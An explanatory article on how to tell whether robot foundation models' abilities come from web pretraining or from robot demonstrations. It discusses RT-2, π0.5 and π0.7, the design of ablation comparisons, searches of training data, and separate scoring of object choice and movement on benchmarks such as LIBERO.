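# Telling web-derived knowledge from demonstration-derived skill in robot foundation models

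## How web data and robot demonstrations end up in one policy

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into a robot's next movement. Since 2023, many developers have built policies by taking neural networks already trained on images and text from the web and training them further on recordings of robots at work. These policies, often called robot foundation models, sometimes act correctly on things that appear in none of the recordings.

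The best-known examples come from Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023). In one, the team told a mobile robot arm to "move coke can near X", where X was the letter itself. The demonstrations showed robots picking up, moving and knocking over things in an office kitchen, and the team reports that none contained the knowledge of symbols the instruction requires. The robot usually moved the can to the letter anyway (the larger of two RT-2 models succeeded in 93% of trials on this and two similar instructions). Brohan and colleagues credit the web data. That is plausible, but checking it requires knowing what each kind of data could have taught the model and how it influenced the arm's movements.

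### What each kind of data teaches

A vision-language model (VLM) is a network trained on web images and text that takes an image and a text prompt and produces text. It produces this text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, such as words, pieces of words and numbers. During training, the network receives an image with a question or the start of a caption, and predicts the following text one token at a time. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, to correct errors by making the right token more likely. After training on enough pictures of keyboards and road signs with text that names the letters on them, the network can connect the shape of an X with its name.

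Web data here means image-text examples without robot actions, such as captions, questions and answers, and object locations. Most of RT-2's web data came from WebLI, a collection of around 10 billion image-text pairs in 109 languages. Filtering kept the 10% of pairs whose image and text matched best, about 1 billion. The web data also included many smaller captioning and question-answering datasets.

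Robot demonstrations are recorded episodes, usually driven by a person, that pair observations and an instruction with actions. Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026), in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, describe two common ways of driving. The operator either works the robot like a puppet through a special interface, or wears a virtual-reality headset and steers with tracked handheld devices. RT-2's demonstrations came from 13 robots over 17 months. Each episode has an instruction based on one of seven skills, such as "Move Object Near Object".

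A policy learns from such episodes by imitation, also known as behaviour cloning. For each recorded moment, the network receives the image and the instruction and is trained to output the operator's action. Training rewards only how closely the network matches that action, not whether it completes the task. The network can learn how to close a gripper around a can, what kind of movement "near" calls for, and the names of the objects in that kitchen.

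In the instruction about the can, the movement seems to come from the demonstrations and the knowledge of the X from the web. Brohan and colleagues expected roughly this division. They thought nouns, relations and visual concepts would carry over from web data but new motions would not.

The web data is far larger than the robot data. RT-2 takes its robot data from its predecessor, RT-1, whose dataset holds 130,000 episodes of 700 tasks, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025). That is one episode for about every 7,700 filtered web pairs, although this ratio exaggerates the gap because an episode contains many camera frames. Robot datasets have grown since. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, puts the demonstrations behind π0, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, at about 10,000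 hours, and those behind the newer LingBot-VLA at about 20,000. People had to operate robots to record those hours, while the web pairs already existed, so developers would very much like policies to learn part of what they need from web data.

### From text to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model (VLM) further trained to output robot actions from camera images and an instruction. The part of a VLA that comes from the VLM is called its backbone. The difficulty is that a VLM produces words, while a robot arm needs distances and angles.

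RT-2 writes the distances and angles of a robot's movements as text. At each step the policy outputs eight integers: a flag for continuing or ending the episode, three numbers for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one for how far the gripper extends. All except the flag are continuous, so Brohan and colleagues divided the range of each into 256 equal bins and kept only the bin number. The tokens for these numbers are called action tokens. PaLI-X, one of the two VLMs the team adapted, already had a token for every integer up to 1,000. In the other, PaLM-E, they overwrote the 256 least frequent tokens.

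Google DeepMind (2023) gave an example string when it announced the model: "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The leading 1 is the flag, and it evidently means "carry on", since all the action strings that Brohan and colleagues print for robots at work start with it. The next three numbers move the gripper along the x, y and z axes. The distance depends on the range that the bins divide. If, for example, the range ran from −10 cm to +10 cm, each of the 256 bins would be about 0.08 cm wide. Counting bins from 0 and taking the middle of each, 128 would then mean almost no movement along x, 91 about 2.9 cm in the negative direction along y, and 241 about 8.9 cm in the positive direction along z. The numbers 5, 101 and 127 rotate the gripper, with 5 close to one end of its range, and 217 sets the gripper's extension. The robot carries out this small step, the camera supplies a new image, and the model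 produces the next string. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters (weights), does this one to three times a second.

Training needs no new machinery, because a moment from a demonstration now looks like any other question about a picture. The question is what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction, and the correct answer is the operator's action string. Writing $a_k$ for the $k$-th token of that string, the network learns to minimise

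$$-\sum_{k=1}^{8}\log p(a_k \mid \text{image},\ \text{instruction},\ a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}).$$

RT-2 trains with the vision-language model's ordinary next-token objective, which on robot data is also the behaviour-cloning loss. It has no layers reserved for action. The same weights produce captions and movements, so nobody can single out one part of the network as the part that holds web knowledge.

Many newer policies instead use an action expert, a smaller added network that turns the backbone's features (its internal numerical description of the image and the instruction) into continuous robot movements. π0's action expert uses flow matching, which Kadam and Parsa call the current default in frontier systems. It learns to turn random numbers into a plausible movement through a series of small adjustments. It also produces a chunk of future movements together, whereas RT-2 generates a single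 movement token by token. Kawaharazuka and colleagues note that π0 can generate up to 50 actions per second this way.

An action expert usually starts out untrained, so it has to learn movement from action data. But the effects of web data and robot data aren't cleanly divided between the backbone and the expert, at least in π0, because the expert reads from the backbone at every layer and training on robot data also changes the backbone. Stulp and colleagues warn that these changes can weaken the backbone's language understanding.

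### Where web data can enter, and what an experimenter can take out

The standard way to measure an ingredient's contribution is an ablation, which removes or changes that ingredient, keeps the rest fixed and compares the results. Web data is hard to ablate because it can be in several places at once, and removing it from one leaves it in the others.

Most web-derived knowledge enters the policy through its initial weights. Web pretraining is the training on web data that comes before any training on robot actions. Fine-tuning means continuing to train that pretrained model, on robot demonstrations only unless stated otherwise. To remove web pretraining, an experimenter trains from scratch, using the same architecture and demonstrations but starting from random weights. This comparison is blunt because a network with random weights lacks not only the concept being tested but also English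 and the ability to tell a can from the table it stands on. If performance collapses, the experimenter can't tell which of these was missing. Swapping in a different pretrained model is less drastic, and it shows whether the policy's abilities change with the underlying VLM.

The term "pretraining" causes confusion in two ways. First, roboticists also use it for a first round of training on large robot datasets. Kadam and Parsa list several policies that skip robot pretraining, including VLA-0 and SimVLA, but both of these build on pretrained VLMs and so still draw on web data. Second, web pretraining sometimes includes robot data. PaLM-E's original training mixture included robot images with questions about high-level planning, and Brohan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these images can resemble the scenes in their generalisation tests. The images came without low-level actions,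 but they could still have taught the model what such scenes look like.

A policy can also be co-trained, which means training it on robot demonstrations and other data, such as web data, in the same phase. Brohan and colleagues call this co-fine-tuning. They raised the share of robot data to about 50% of the mixture for the PaLI-X version of their model and about 66% for the PaLM-E version, because web pairs would otherwise have far outnumbered the demonstrations. For comparison, an experimenter can remove the web data and fine-tune on the demonstrations alone. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) includes a similar comparison between two versions of a recent policy, one trained only on action trajectories and the other also trained on captioning, question answering and spatial grounding (locating named things in an image).

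Comparing policies trained with and without co-training tests only the value of continued exposure to web data, because both versions start from the same web-pretrained weights. The 55-billion-parameter RT-2 model trained for 80,000 steps on batches of 2,048 examples, about half of them from the web. That makes some 82 million web examples, less than a tenth of the filtered billion. These numbers suggest that co-training mainly reinforces what the model has already learned, and Brohan and colleagues likewise say it helps by keeping the model from forgetting concepts it already had. If a policy does no worse without co-training, it may therefore have forgotten little. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training Large Behavior Models* (2026) puts forward the same hypothesis about forgetting and also varies the timing, with some policies receiving the extra data alongside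 the robot data and others in separate phases.

A third approach keeps the VLM out of the policy's weights. In MOO, another policy from 2023, a VLM finds the named object and marks it with a single coloured pixel, and a separately trained policy acts on the marked image. In other systems, the VLM draws a path or a grasp point. Experimenters can replace the VLM with a weaker one, or add the mark by hand, without changing the policy, which makes it easier than in any other arrangement to tell whether a behaviour comes from web data or demonstrations. However, the policy receives only the information from the VLM that the mark can convey.

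Experimenters are most likely to overlook the web knowledge that reaches a policy through the robot data. Stulp and colleagues describe how developers now use pretrained VLMs to relabel existing demonstrations with richer descriptions. The policy Hi Robot learned partly from synthetic prompts written by a VLM. A file labelled "robot data" may therefore contain a good deal of web knowledge in the form of text, and a policy fine-tuned on "robot data only" still receives it. The remedy is to retrain on the episodes' original labels. Text alone can matter, as results from embodied chain-of-thought show. In this method, the policy writes out plans, subtasks and object positions before it moves. Kadam and Parsa report that it raised the success rate of an open VLA by 28 percentage points with synthetic reasoning text and no additional robot episodes, though the gain may come as much from working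 in steps as from any knowledge in the text.

Some developers also train on videos of people handling objects, including clips from the web, and infer approximate actions from the changes between frames. These videos could teach a policy movements as well as concepts. If a policy was trained on them, we cannot assume, even as a starting point, that its concepts came from web data and its movements from robot demonstrations.

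### What depends on the answer

Knowing which data a capability comes from helps a developer decide what to collect. Suppose a kitchen robot keeps failing on an unseen category, meaning a kind of object absent from the robot demonstrations (such as a garlic press), rather than a new instance of a familiar kind (such as another mug). If recognition of such objects comes from web data, a better VLM or more captioned images may fix the problem cheaply. If it comes from the variety of the demonstrations, the developer needs operators and many more objects, or perhaps cross-embodiment data, which are demonstrations recorded on robots of a different build from the one being tested. Kadam and Parsa list the question of which data build which capabilities as an open problem in the field, and note that developers usually set their data mixtures by rule of thumb.

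Whoever decides where a robot may safely work needs to know where its competence is likely to end. A policy whose understanding comes from the web should handle a wide range of names and symbols but fail at unfamiliar movements. RT-2's recorded failures fit that pattern. It did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding a towel and grasping objects by the handle. In a tabletop test, it went to the right object, a pen, but pushed it so that it rolled off the table. Such a trial counts towards the language-following rate, which is how often the robot goes for the object or place named in the instruction, but not towards the success rate, which is how often it completes the whole task.

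The boundary would be different for a policy that had learned its letters from the demonstrations, perhaps from the print on cans and crisp packets. It might manage X and 3 and then fail on the next symbol, even though the movement required was the same. Stulp and colleagues point out that robotics benchmarks rarely measure what prior knowledge contributes, so an overseer cannot tell from a good overall score which of the two policies the kitchen robot is running.

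## Stating the claim and checking what the robot data already contain

The usual evidence that a robot's knowledge came from the web is that the robot succeeds at something its demonstrations did not include. For example, Brohan and colleagues gave RT-2 the instruction "put strawberry into the correct bowl", which requires knowing that a strawberry belongs with similar fruit. The robot data contained no such interaction, so they infer that the knowledge came from the vision-language data. They call an ability "emergent" if it both goes beyond what the robot data demonstrate and arises through transfer from the web.

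The two parts of the claim need separate checks. Searching the robot data can support the claim that something is missing from them, but not that web data supplied it, because the policy might have generalised from similar demonstrations. To show that web data supplied it, the policy must be compared with one trained without web data.

### Turning the claim into a comparison

Suppose a developer can train a policy with or without web data, and with or without demonstrations, and then gives every version the same test. Write $S(w, r)$ for the score, where $w$ is 1 if the policy had web data and 0 if it didn't, and $r$ does the same for robot demonstrations. The web effect is the drop in score when the developer takes away the web data and keeps everything else:

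$$\text{web effect} = S(1,1) - S(0,1).$$

The demonstration effect is $S(1,1) - S(1,0)$. Here are some invented scores out of 100 for a test in which the robot must put objects next to letters:

| | With demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| With web data | 80 | 0 |
| Without web data | 20 | 0 |

Both scores without demonstrations are 0 because a network that has never seen an action can't drive an arm. The web effect is 80 − 20 = 60 and the demonstration effect is 80 − 0 = 80. Together they make 140, although the full policy scored only 80. The excess is the interaction between the two ingredients,

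$$S(1,1) - S(1,0) - S(0,1) + S(0,0) = 80 - 0 - 20 + 0 = 60.$$

These 60 points disappear if the developer removes either ingredient, so adding the two effects counts them twice.

This is why no single share of the score can be attributed to the web data. If the developer adds web data first, the score stays at 0, and the demonstrations get credit for all 80 points. If the demonstrations go in first, they add 20 points and the web data add the other 60, or three quarters of the total. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, would average over the two orders and give 30 points to the web data and 50 to the demonstrations. These figures add up to 80, but the split is only a convention, because adding web data never raised the score by 30 points.

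The web effect is more useful than the demonstration effect, because on any test that requires movement the demonstration effect equals the whole score, whatever the web data contributed. But the web effect depends on which demonstrations were used. If the developer recorded a thousand new episodes with letters in them, $S(0,1)$ might rise from 20 to 70 while $S(1,1)$ stayed at 80. The web effect would then fall to 10 even though the web data hadn't changed.

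A testable version of the claim therefore specifies the web data removed, the demonstrations kept, the test and the score. An example is "With these demonstrations, removing web pretraining lowers the robot's success rate at going to the named letter from 80% to 20%, on letters we could not find in the demonstrations."

### Taught, preserved or made easier

Even a large web effect does not show how the web data helped. They may have taught the policy the concept, or kept it from forgetting a concept it already had. They may also have made training easier in general, because a network that starts with good visual features and can already process English will learn almost any task better from the same demonstrations.

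If web data only make training easier, familiar tasks should suffer without them too. Suppose removing web data lowers the score on letters from 80 to 20 and the score on familiar cans and bowls from 90 to 30. Both tests lose 60 points, so the result has nothing to do with letters in particular. If the familiar score falls only from 90 to 85, the developer can subtract one loss from the other:

$$(80-20) - (90-85) = 55.$$

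These 55 points are much better evidence about letters. The familiar task should require the same movements and be about as hard. Otherwise, performance on it may stay high simply because it is easy. The same 55 points could also appear if good visual features helped the policy learn its letters from the print on cans in the demonstrations. Only a search of the demonstrations can rule out that possibility.

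To separate what web data teaches from what it preserves, the developer has to vary web data independently in pretraining ($p$) and co-training ($c$). With demonstrations present throughout, $S(p{=}1, c{=}0) - S(p{=}0, c{=}0)$ is the effect of web pretraining, and $S(p{=}1, c{=}1) - S(p{=}1, c{=}0)$ is what co-training adds. Brohan and colleagues attribute the second difference to forgetting, which co-training reduces, but co-training data can also contain things that pretraining lacked. A simple test is to ask the original VLM, before any robot training, to locate the object in a picture. If it can, and the policy fine-tuned on demonstrations alone no longer finds the object, forgetting is a good explanation. If the original VLM can't locate the object either, co-training probably taught the policy to find it.

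Published claims often blur this distinction. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a successor to π0 that tidies kitchens and bedrooms in homes it has never seen. They found that the policy did worse on unseen object categories without web data in its training mixture, and conjectured that the broad knowledge of objects in the web data lets it understand commands about those categories. Their explanation suggests teaching, but the result fits preservation just as well because both versions started from PaliGemma, a VLM already trained on web data.

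### Five things the demonstrations may lack

"Not in the robot data" can mean at least five things, and each requires a different search.

| Missing from the demonstrations | Where to look | Possible sources of a success |
|---|---|---|
| The word | Instructions and subtask labels, including synonyms and misspellings | Web text, or a demonstrated phrase with a similar meaning |
| The object | Camera images, including their backgrounds | Web images, or a resemblance to demonstrated objects |
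| The word paired with the object | Labels of the episodes that show the object | Web data that name the object, or elimination among the objects on the table |
| The movement | Recorded actions, whatever the object | Similar demonstrated movements |
| The whole task | Sequences of steps | A new combination of demonstrated parts |

It is easy to overlook the difference between an object that is missing from the robot data and one that appears there but is never paired with its name. Suppose a garlic press lies in an open drawer in 200 episodes, but the robot never touches it and no instruction mentions it. The policy could learn from these episodes what a garlic press looks like, but not what it is called. If it later picks up the garlic press on command, only the name needs a source outside the demonstrations. A developer who searched only the labels would wrongly claim that the policy had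 never seen one.

A policy can also match a name to an object by elimination, without having learned that pairing. If the counter holds four familiar objects and one unfamiliar one, the policy could find the "garlic press" by ruling out the four whose names it has learned. The other objects in such a test should therefore be unfamiliar too.

The best test of a web-derived concept pairs a word or object missing from the robot data with a movement the robot has practised often, because Brohan and colleagues don't expect web data to supply new motions. A clumsy grasp is then less likely to hide correct recognition. If the movement also seems to be missing from the data and the robot still succeeds, the most likely explanations are that the developer's search missed examples of it or that the policy adapted a similar movement from its demonstrations.

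The absence of a whole task from the robot data is the weakest evidence for web knowledge. A robot that has put apples on plates and pears in bowls may never have put an apple in a bowl, but it can learn everything it needs for that task from the demonstrations.

### How published tests draw the line

Black and colleagues test new instances of familiar categories separately from unseen categories. The familiar objects include tongs, scissors, a can opener, cups and cutting boards, in versions the robot hasn't seen before. The unseen categories are a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and a pair of safety goggles. The robot needs little from web data to recognize a new pair of scissors, because the demonstrations already pair the word with similar shapes, but it needs much more to recognize a funnel.

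They state that none of the five categories was present in the training set, but they don't describe a search. "Training set" presumably means the robot data here, because co-training could not have taught the policy these categories if the web data lacked them too. Even for the robot data, this is a strong claim. The robots recorded about 400 hours in around 100 homes, and the mixture also includes episodes from fixed arms in other homes, laboratory recordings and a large open-source collection. It's believable that no instruction asked for a funnel, but harder to believe that the cameras never recorded a pill bottle or lighter on a counter. The statement is safest if it means only that the robot data never used these categories' names or paired them with the objects.

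The result also depends on how finely one divides the categories. A pill bottle is a new category compared with cups and tongs, but a robot that tidies kitchens has probably handled other bottles. Black and colleagues note that each additional home brings new household items, and they think this variety helps the policy with categories it hasn't met. Success with the pill bottle could therefore come partly from the variety of items in the robot data.

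*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, Toyota Research Institute, 2026) uses "unseen" in several senses, each with its own test. Its eight "unseen tasks" require skills missing from the training data, but the objects and environments are familiar. In one, the robot must put an apple and then a pear on a plate. Another tests recombination: the demonstrations show object A going onto C and B onto D, and the robot must put A onto D. A policy could do that without web data. Other tasks, such as telling fruit from vegetables or picking out "red food", also require knowing what the words mean. An average over all eight therefore mixes new combinations of demonstrated parts with knowledge of word meanings.

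Their tests on real robots are more useful because they separate new wording from new objects. In the "instruction generalization" test, the objects and the required results stay the same but the wording changes, so that pens become "writing tools" and a brush becomes "the handle with soft bristles". The demonstrations include these objects but presumably don't pair them with those phrases. In the "unseen objects" test, the objects are new but the wording follows a familiar template. A policy can fail either test and pass the other, so a developer who ran only one wouldn't know whether the policy had trouble with the wording or the object.

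However, "unseen" in that last test means absent from the data for the target robot, a pair of Franka arms with 53,411 demonstrations. Some of the policies also train on 466,415 demonstrations from 12 other robot setups, and some of the 52 "unseen" objects might appear there. This is a considerable concern for Lin and colleagues' final policy, which trains on the other robots' demonstrations, but matters little when they add only vision-language data to the target robot's demonstrations.

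They also describe three long tasks, including packing a string bag and storing clean dishes, as unseen. Here "unseen" means only that the tasks were absent from the training before fine-tuning. The policies then receive 200 demonstrations of each task, so success shows that they learn quickly but is little evidence that they already knew how to do the task.

### The air fryer in π0.7

π0.7, a policy released in April 2026, is the clearest example of how hard it is to establish that a task is absent from the robot data. Its technical report, *π0.7* by Ai, Amin and colleagues, presents several tasks as new. The short ones include pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a rice cooker, wiping headphones with a cloth and spinning a desk fan. The longer ones are loading an air fryer with a sweet potato, emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel.

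They mostly count a short task as novel if the team didn't set out to collect data for it. For the longer tasks, they make the stronger claim that the robot data contained no episodes of them, although similar appliances appeared in human videos and external datasets. They also excluded from training all the data that the robots generated by themselves in tests of generalisation, a sensible way to keep earlier attempts at a test task from becoming training examples. However, this exclusion doesn't establish what the operators happened to record in people's kitchens.

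Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes the team's search for where the robot had learned what an air fryer is. After "a lot of searching" they found two episodes from a home. One is labelled "push the frying basket into the airfryer", and the other is labelled with an instruction to set the basket down at the far left of the counter. They also found air-fryer data recorded with a Franka arm in DROID, an open-source dataset. They consider these episodes quite different from the robot's behaviour in the test, and think the knowledge probably comes from both robot episodes and web pretraining.

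The announcement doesn't explain how the team searched or estimate how much they could have missed. Neither the announcement nor the technical report describes a similar search for the toaster oven, the French press or the rice cooker.

In the announcement's DROID clip, the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* that this is very close in structure to loading a sweet potato. The scoring rubric from Ai and colleagues gives the robot one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the potato, placing it inside and closing the air fryer. The DROID clip covers opening and placing, and the company says the home episodes cover closing. The remaining step is picking up the potato, and robots in these datasets pick up objects all the time.

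The robot data therefore contained the word, the object, labels pairing the two, and a near match for each movement. The searchers didn't find the whole task performed on the robot used in the test. Physical Intelligence can fairly call the behaviour a new combination, because the matching pieces come from different robots and scenes. But since air fryers do appear in the robot data, their absence can't be used as evidence that the robot learned from the web what an air fryer is. It may well have learned this from the web, because two home episodes and some DROID data are very little compared with a VLM's training data, and captioned pictures of air fryers are surely common online. Settling the question would require a comparison with a version trained without web data. Ai and colleagues report no such version, though they tested versions without episode metadata, without the robots' self-generated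 data and without parts of the human-collected robot data.

One of these comparisons does bear on the question. It compared a policy trained without the 20% of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks with a policy trained without a random 20%. The policy without the varied data did substantially worse on some of the short "unseen" tasks. The variety of the demonstrations therefore contributes to success on these tasks, even though the demonstrations weren't collected for them.

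Two other sources of knowledge complicate the air-fryer result, the first being a person who coaches the robot. When the robot received only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", it completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when someone coached it through steps such as "open the air fryer". A coached robot still has to know what the words refer to and how to carry out each step, but the coach supplies the knowledge that the air fryer must be opened before food goes in. A coached score therefore shouldn't count as evidence that the policy learned this from the web.

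Web knowledge can also enter through a second network. In some tests, an image generator produces an image of how the scene should look after the next step, and π0.7 receives it along with the instruction. The developers built this generator from BAGEL, a model pretrained on web-scale image data, and then trained it on robot and human recordings, among other data. The policy did better on the coached kitchen tasks when it received these images. If π0.7 were retrained from a VLM with no web data, web knowledge could still reach it through the generated images, so a fair version of $S(0,1)$ would have to remove them too.

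Ai and colleagues acknowledge that in such large datasets it is hard to determine which tasks are truly "seen" or "unseen", because a related skill may appear under a different label or in the middle of another task. They argue that remixing known skills is the essence of compositional generalisation anyway, and that the practical consequences are similar because the user gets the task done without collecting new data. That is right for someone who wants a sweet potato cooked, but not for someone deciding what data to collect next, because that decision depends on where the skills came from.

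### Making a search informative

An exact search for "air fryer" would have missed the two home labels, which both spell it "airfryer". Another label that Ai and colleagues show has a typo: "put the ketchup in teh fridge". A useful search allows for misspellings, synonyms, brand names and more general words (an operator may have written "close the drawer" while closing an air fryer). It covers subtask labels as well as instructions, and every dataset in the mixture, including open-source robot data and videos of people.

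Text search can't find objects that nobody named. To find these, the developer can run an object detector over the camera images or search for the frames most similar to a photograph of the object. Either way, it is important to watch the best matches, because similarity depends on what one compares. Physical Intelligence judged the DROID clip by how different it looked from the test, while The Decoder judged it by its sequence of actions.

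Whatever the search method, finding nothing means little without an estimate of what share of the relevant episodes the search would find. The developer can estimate this by testing the search on known examples. Suppose annotators pick 50 episodes that contain rare objects and the search finds 45 of them, a rate of 90%. If the data contained two episodes with an air fryer, and misses were independent, the chance of missing both would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the search found only half of the known examples, that chance would be 25%.

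When a search does find near matches, the most direct response is to remove them, retrain and repeat the test. If the score hardly changes, the policy didn't need them. This requires a full training run, which few developers will do for two episodes. Without retraining, a near match only shows what the policy could have learned from, and establishing what it did learn from requires methods that trace the influence of individual training examples.

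Another option is to choose a test in which copying the demonstrations gives the wrong answer. In Ai and colleagues' data, robots clearing a table put the trash in a trash bin and the dishes in a tub. In their "Reverse Bussing" test, the robot was told to put the dishes in the trash bin and the trash in the tub. A policy that repeated its training would fail, which is clear without searching the data. Success is good evidence that the robot follows the instruction, but it doesn't show whether the robot uses knowledge from the web, because all the objects and words are familiar. Their instruction to pick up an object one would use to eat soup is a better test of that. The spoon is familiar but the description is deliberately unusual, so web text is a plausible source of the knowledge that connects them.

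### Robot-like material in the web data

The "web" data in a comparison need the same check, because they may include material about robots or material chosen for use with robots.

The most serious overlap comes from images of robot scenes, such as those paired with planning questions in PaLM-E's original training. These images can't explain how RT-2's arm moves, but they could explain why the policy works with a new background or in a new kitchen. For the version of RT-2 built on PaLM-E, the claim "web pretraining helped with unfamiliar scenes" therefore has to become "pretraining on web data and some robot images helped with unfamiliar scenes". A claim about letters is less affected by this overlap, unless the images or questions involved letters.

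RT-2's tabletop experiments contain a similar mixture. For Language-Table, an environment in which a robot pushes objects around a table, Brohan and colleagues trained a smaller model on several prediction tasks, including visual question answering in the same domain. When this model outperforms policies without such training, web pretraining is only one of the differences between them.

The web data for π0.5 are a milder case of overlap. Besides standard captioning and question-answering datasets, Black and colleagues added web images of indoor scenes and household objects, with boxes marking the objects. These images involve no robot, so knowledge gained from them is web-derived, but they were chosen to suit a household robot. If they include funnels and lighters, the policy's success with those objects shows the value of targeted data, and other developers shouldn't expect the same from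 a general collection of captions.

You can't reliably tell from an example's format whether it counts as web data or robot data. Black and colleagues also drew boxes around relevant objects in the robots' own camera images and trained the policy to predict them. This is the same task as locating objects in web images, but it counts as robot data, and they keep it when they remove the web data. π0.7's training includes captioning both web videos and the company's own robot recordings. Headline proportions can also mislead. In π0.5's first training phase, 97.6% of the examples didn't come from mobile robots doing household tasks, but some of those came from other robots, so the share of web data was lower.

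Lin and colleagues use two collections as their "standard vision-language data", RoboPoint with 8.2 million question-answer pairs and RefSpatial with 20 million, and describe both as designed for robotic scenarios. The questions cover where things are, how they relate to one another, and which point in the image fits a description. Giving the coordinates of "the free space left of the bowl" is close to deciding where a gripper should go. If a policy improves after this training, the benefit may come from practice in pointing rather than from knowing more objects. The result supports adding spatial questions to the mixture, but it doesn't show that ordinary web captions would help as much. It also doesn't measure the effect of the underlying VLM's web pretraining, which all these policies share.

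These overlaps bias the estimated web effect in predictable directions. If the "web" data include robot scenes, removing those data also removes some knowledge of robots, which makes $S(0,1)$ too low and the estimated web effect too high. If text written by a VLM counts as robot data, $S(0,1)$ is too high and the estimated web effect too low. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 describe robot episodes second by second. They avoid this second problem by treating the descriptions as a separate ingredient and leaving them out of their baseline.

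## Scoring the choice of object separately from the movement

The web effect is a difference between two scores, so it depends on what the developer scores. Most developers report the success rate, which doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. For example, a robot told to move a can to the letter X may head for the wrong letter, or it may head for the X and drop the can on the way. Web data is more likely to help with the first failure.

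### Choice times movement

For a task with one target, the success rate is a product:

$$\text{success rate} = P(\text{right target}) \times P(\text{completes the movement} \mid \text{right target}).$$

Suppose a policy trained with web data goes for the right object in 90% of trials and completes the movement in 60% of those. Its success rate is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A policy trained without web data moves just as well but goes for the right object in only half of trials, so its success rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A policy that chose the right object in 90% of trials but completed the movement in only a third of those would also score 0.30. Success rates alone therefore don't show whether the weaker policy needs better recognition or more practice at grasping.

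In *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same split. They call the chance of reaching the right target "binding" and the chance of then completing the movement "competence".

Competence is hard to compare between policies because the developer can measure it only on trials in which the robot chose correctly, and a policy that chooses better attempts more of the hard objects. Suppose two policies have identical motor skill, and each completes 80% of its attempts on cups and 40% on funnels. Both always find the cup, but in 100 trials with each object, the policy without web data finds the funnel 20 times and the policy with web data finds it 80 times. The policy without web data then completes 88 of 120 correct choices (73%), and the policy with web data completes 112 of 180 (62%), so web data appears to have made the movements worse. Calculating competence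 separately for each object avoids this error.

### The drawer and sink test

Black and colleagues report both the language-following rate (how often the robot goes for the named object) and the success rate for π0.5. They tested the robot in two kitchens it had never seen. In each trial, the robot had to move one of five objects in front of it, either into a drawer (tongs, a wooden serving spoon, a can opener, scissors, a small mustard) or into a sink (a cup, a bowl, a plate, a plastic spoon, a cutting board). Another version of the drawer test presents the five unseen categories together, so the robot can't find the funnel by elimination.

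A robot that picked at random would follow the instruction in 20% of trials. Black and colleagues also placed the target further away than the other objects, so that a robot that always grabs the closest object would score 0%. Scores can therefore fall below 20%, and a policy with a strong preference for nearby objects might need some understanding of the instruction just to reach that level.

The chance level matters when comparing tests with different numbers of objects. If a policy knows the right object in a fraction $k$ of trials and otherwise guesses evenly among $n$ objects, its language-following rate is $L = k + (1-k)/n$, and so

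$$k = \frac{L - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}.$$

A rate of 60% gives $k = 0.5$ with five objects but $k = 0.2$ with two, which is a much weaker result.

For π0.5, scoring the choice of object separately revealed a drop on unseen categories without web data that didn't show up as a significant difference in the overall household scores. But the language-following rate can also change for reasons other than web data. Black and colleagues also tested a version of π0 that trained only on robot actions but learned them partly as discrete tokens. It followed language almost as often as π0.5 and far more often than the original π0, which they attribute to the training on discrete tokens. A comparison meant to isolate the effect of web data should therefore keep the action format the same.

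### Changing or removing the instruction

A policy can also go to the right object without using the instruction at all. This happens easily when the scene contains only one sensible target. Zhang and colleagues tested π0 on four tasks with objects it had never handled, and it succeeded in 54 of 200 trials. But 47 of those successes came from the single task "put the white bowl on the plate", in which the movement it had practised with a black bowl was already the right answer. On the other three tasks it managed 7 out of 150. (Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the white bowl as a reference case.)

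Their tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks that is the standard benchmark for VLAs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny changes in where the objects start. In many of them, the scene alone is enough to identify the task. A network can then match the operator's actions by recognising the scene and repeating the usual movement, so imitation does little to make it learn from the instruction.

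The most direct control is to keep the scene and change the instruction. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LIBERO-Plus* by naming a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the trials they examined, the robot carried out the original task. When told to pick up the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup, and in another scene it picked up the butter when told to pick up the tomato sauce.

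Zhang and colleagues report results for three similar swaps, in which the robot had to put the chocolate pudding, the cream cheese or the wine bottle on a plate in scenes where the demonstrations put a mug or a bowl there. π0.5 succeeded in 46 of 150 trials, π0 in 3, and OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of the open policy OpenVLA, in none. On ten unmodified tasks, the same policies scored 94%, 86% and 98%. The LIBERO demonstrations include and name all three objects, so the policies could have learned these words from the robot data alone and still failed to act on them.

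Another control is to take the instruction away. The score that remains is the real chance level for the test, because it measures how far the policy gets on the scene alone. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its score on LIBERO's "Object" tasks hardly changed. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0, with a steering method that the paper proposes, had these success rates:

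| LIBERO task group | Success rate with a generic command |
|---|---|
| Object | 96.2% |
| Spatial | 79.0% |
| Long | 69.4% |
| Goal | 5.4% |

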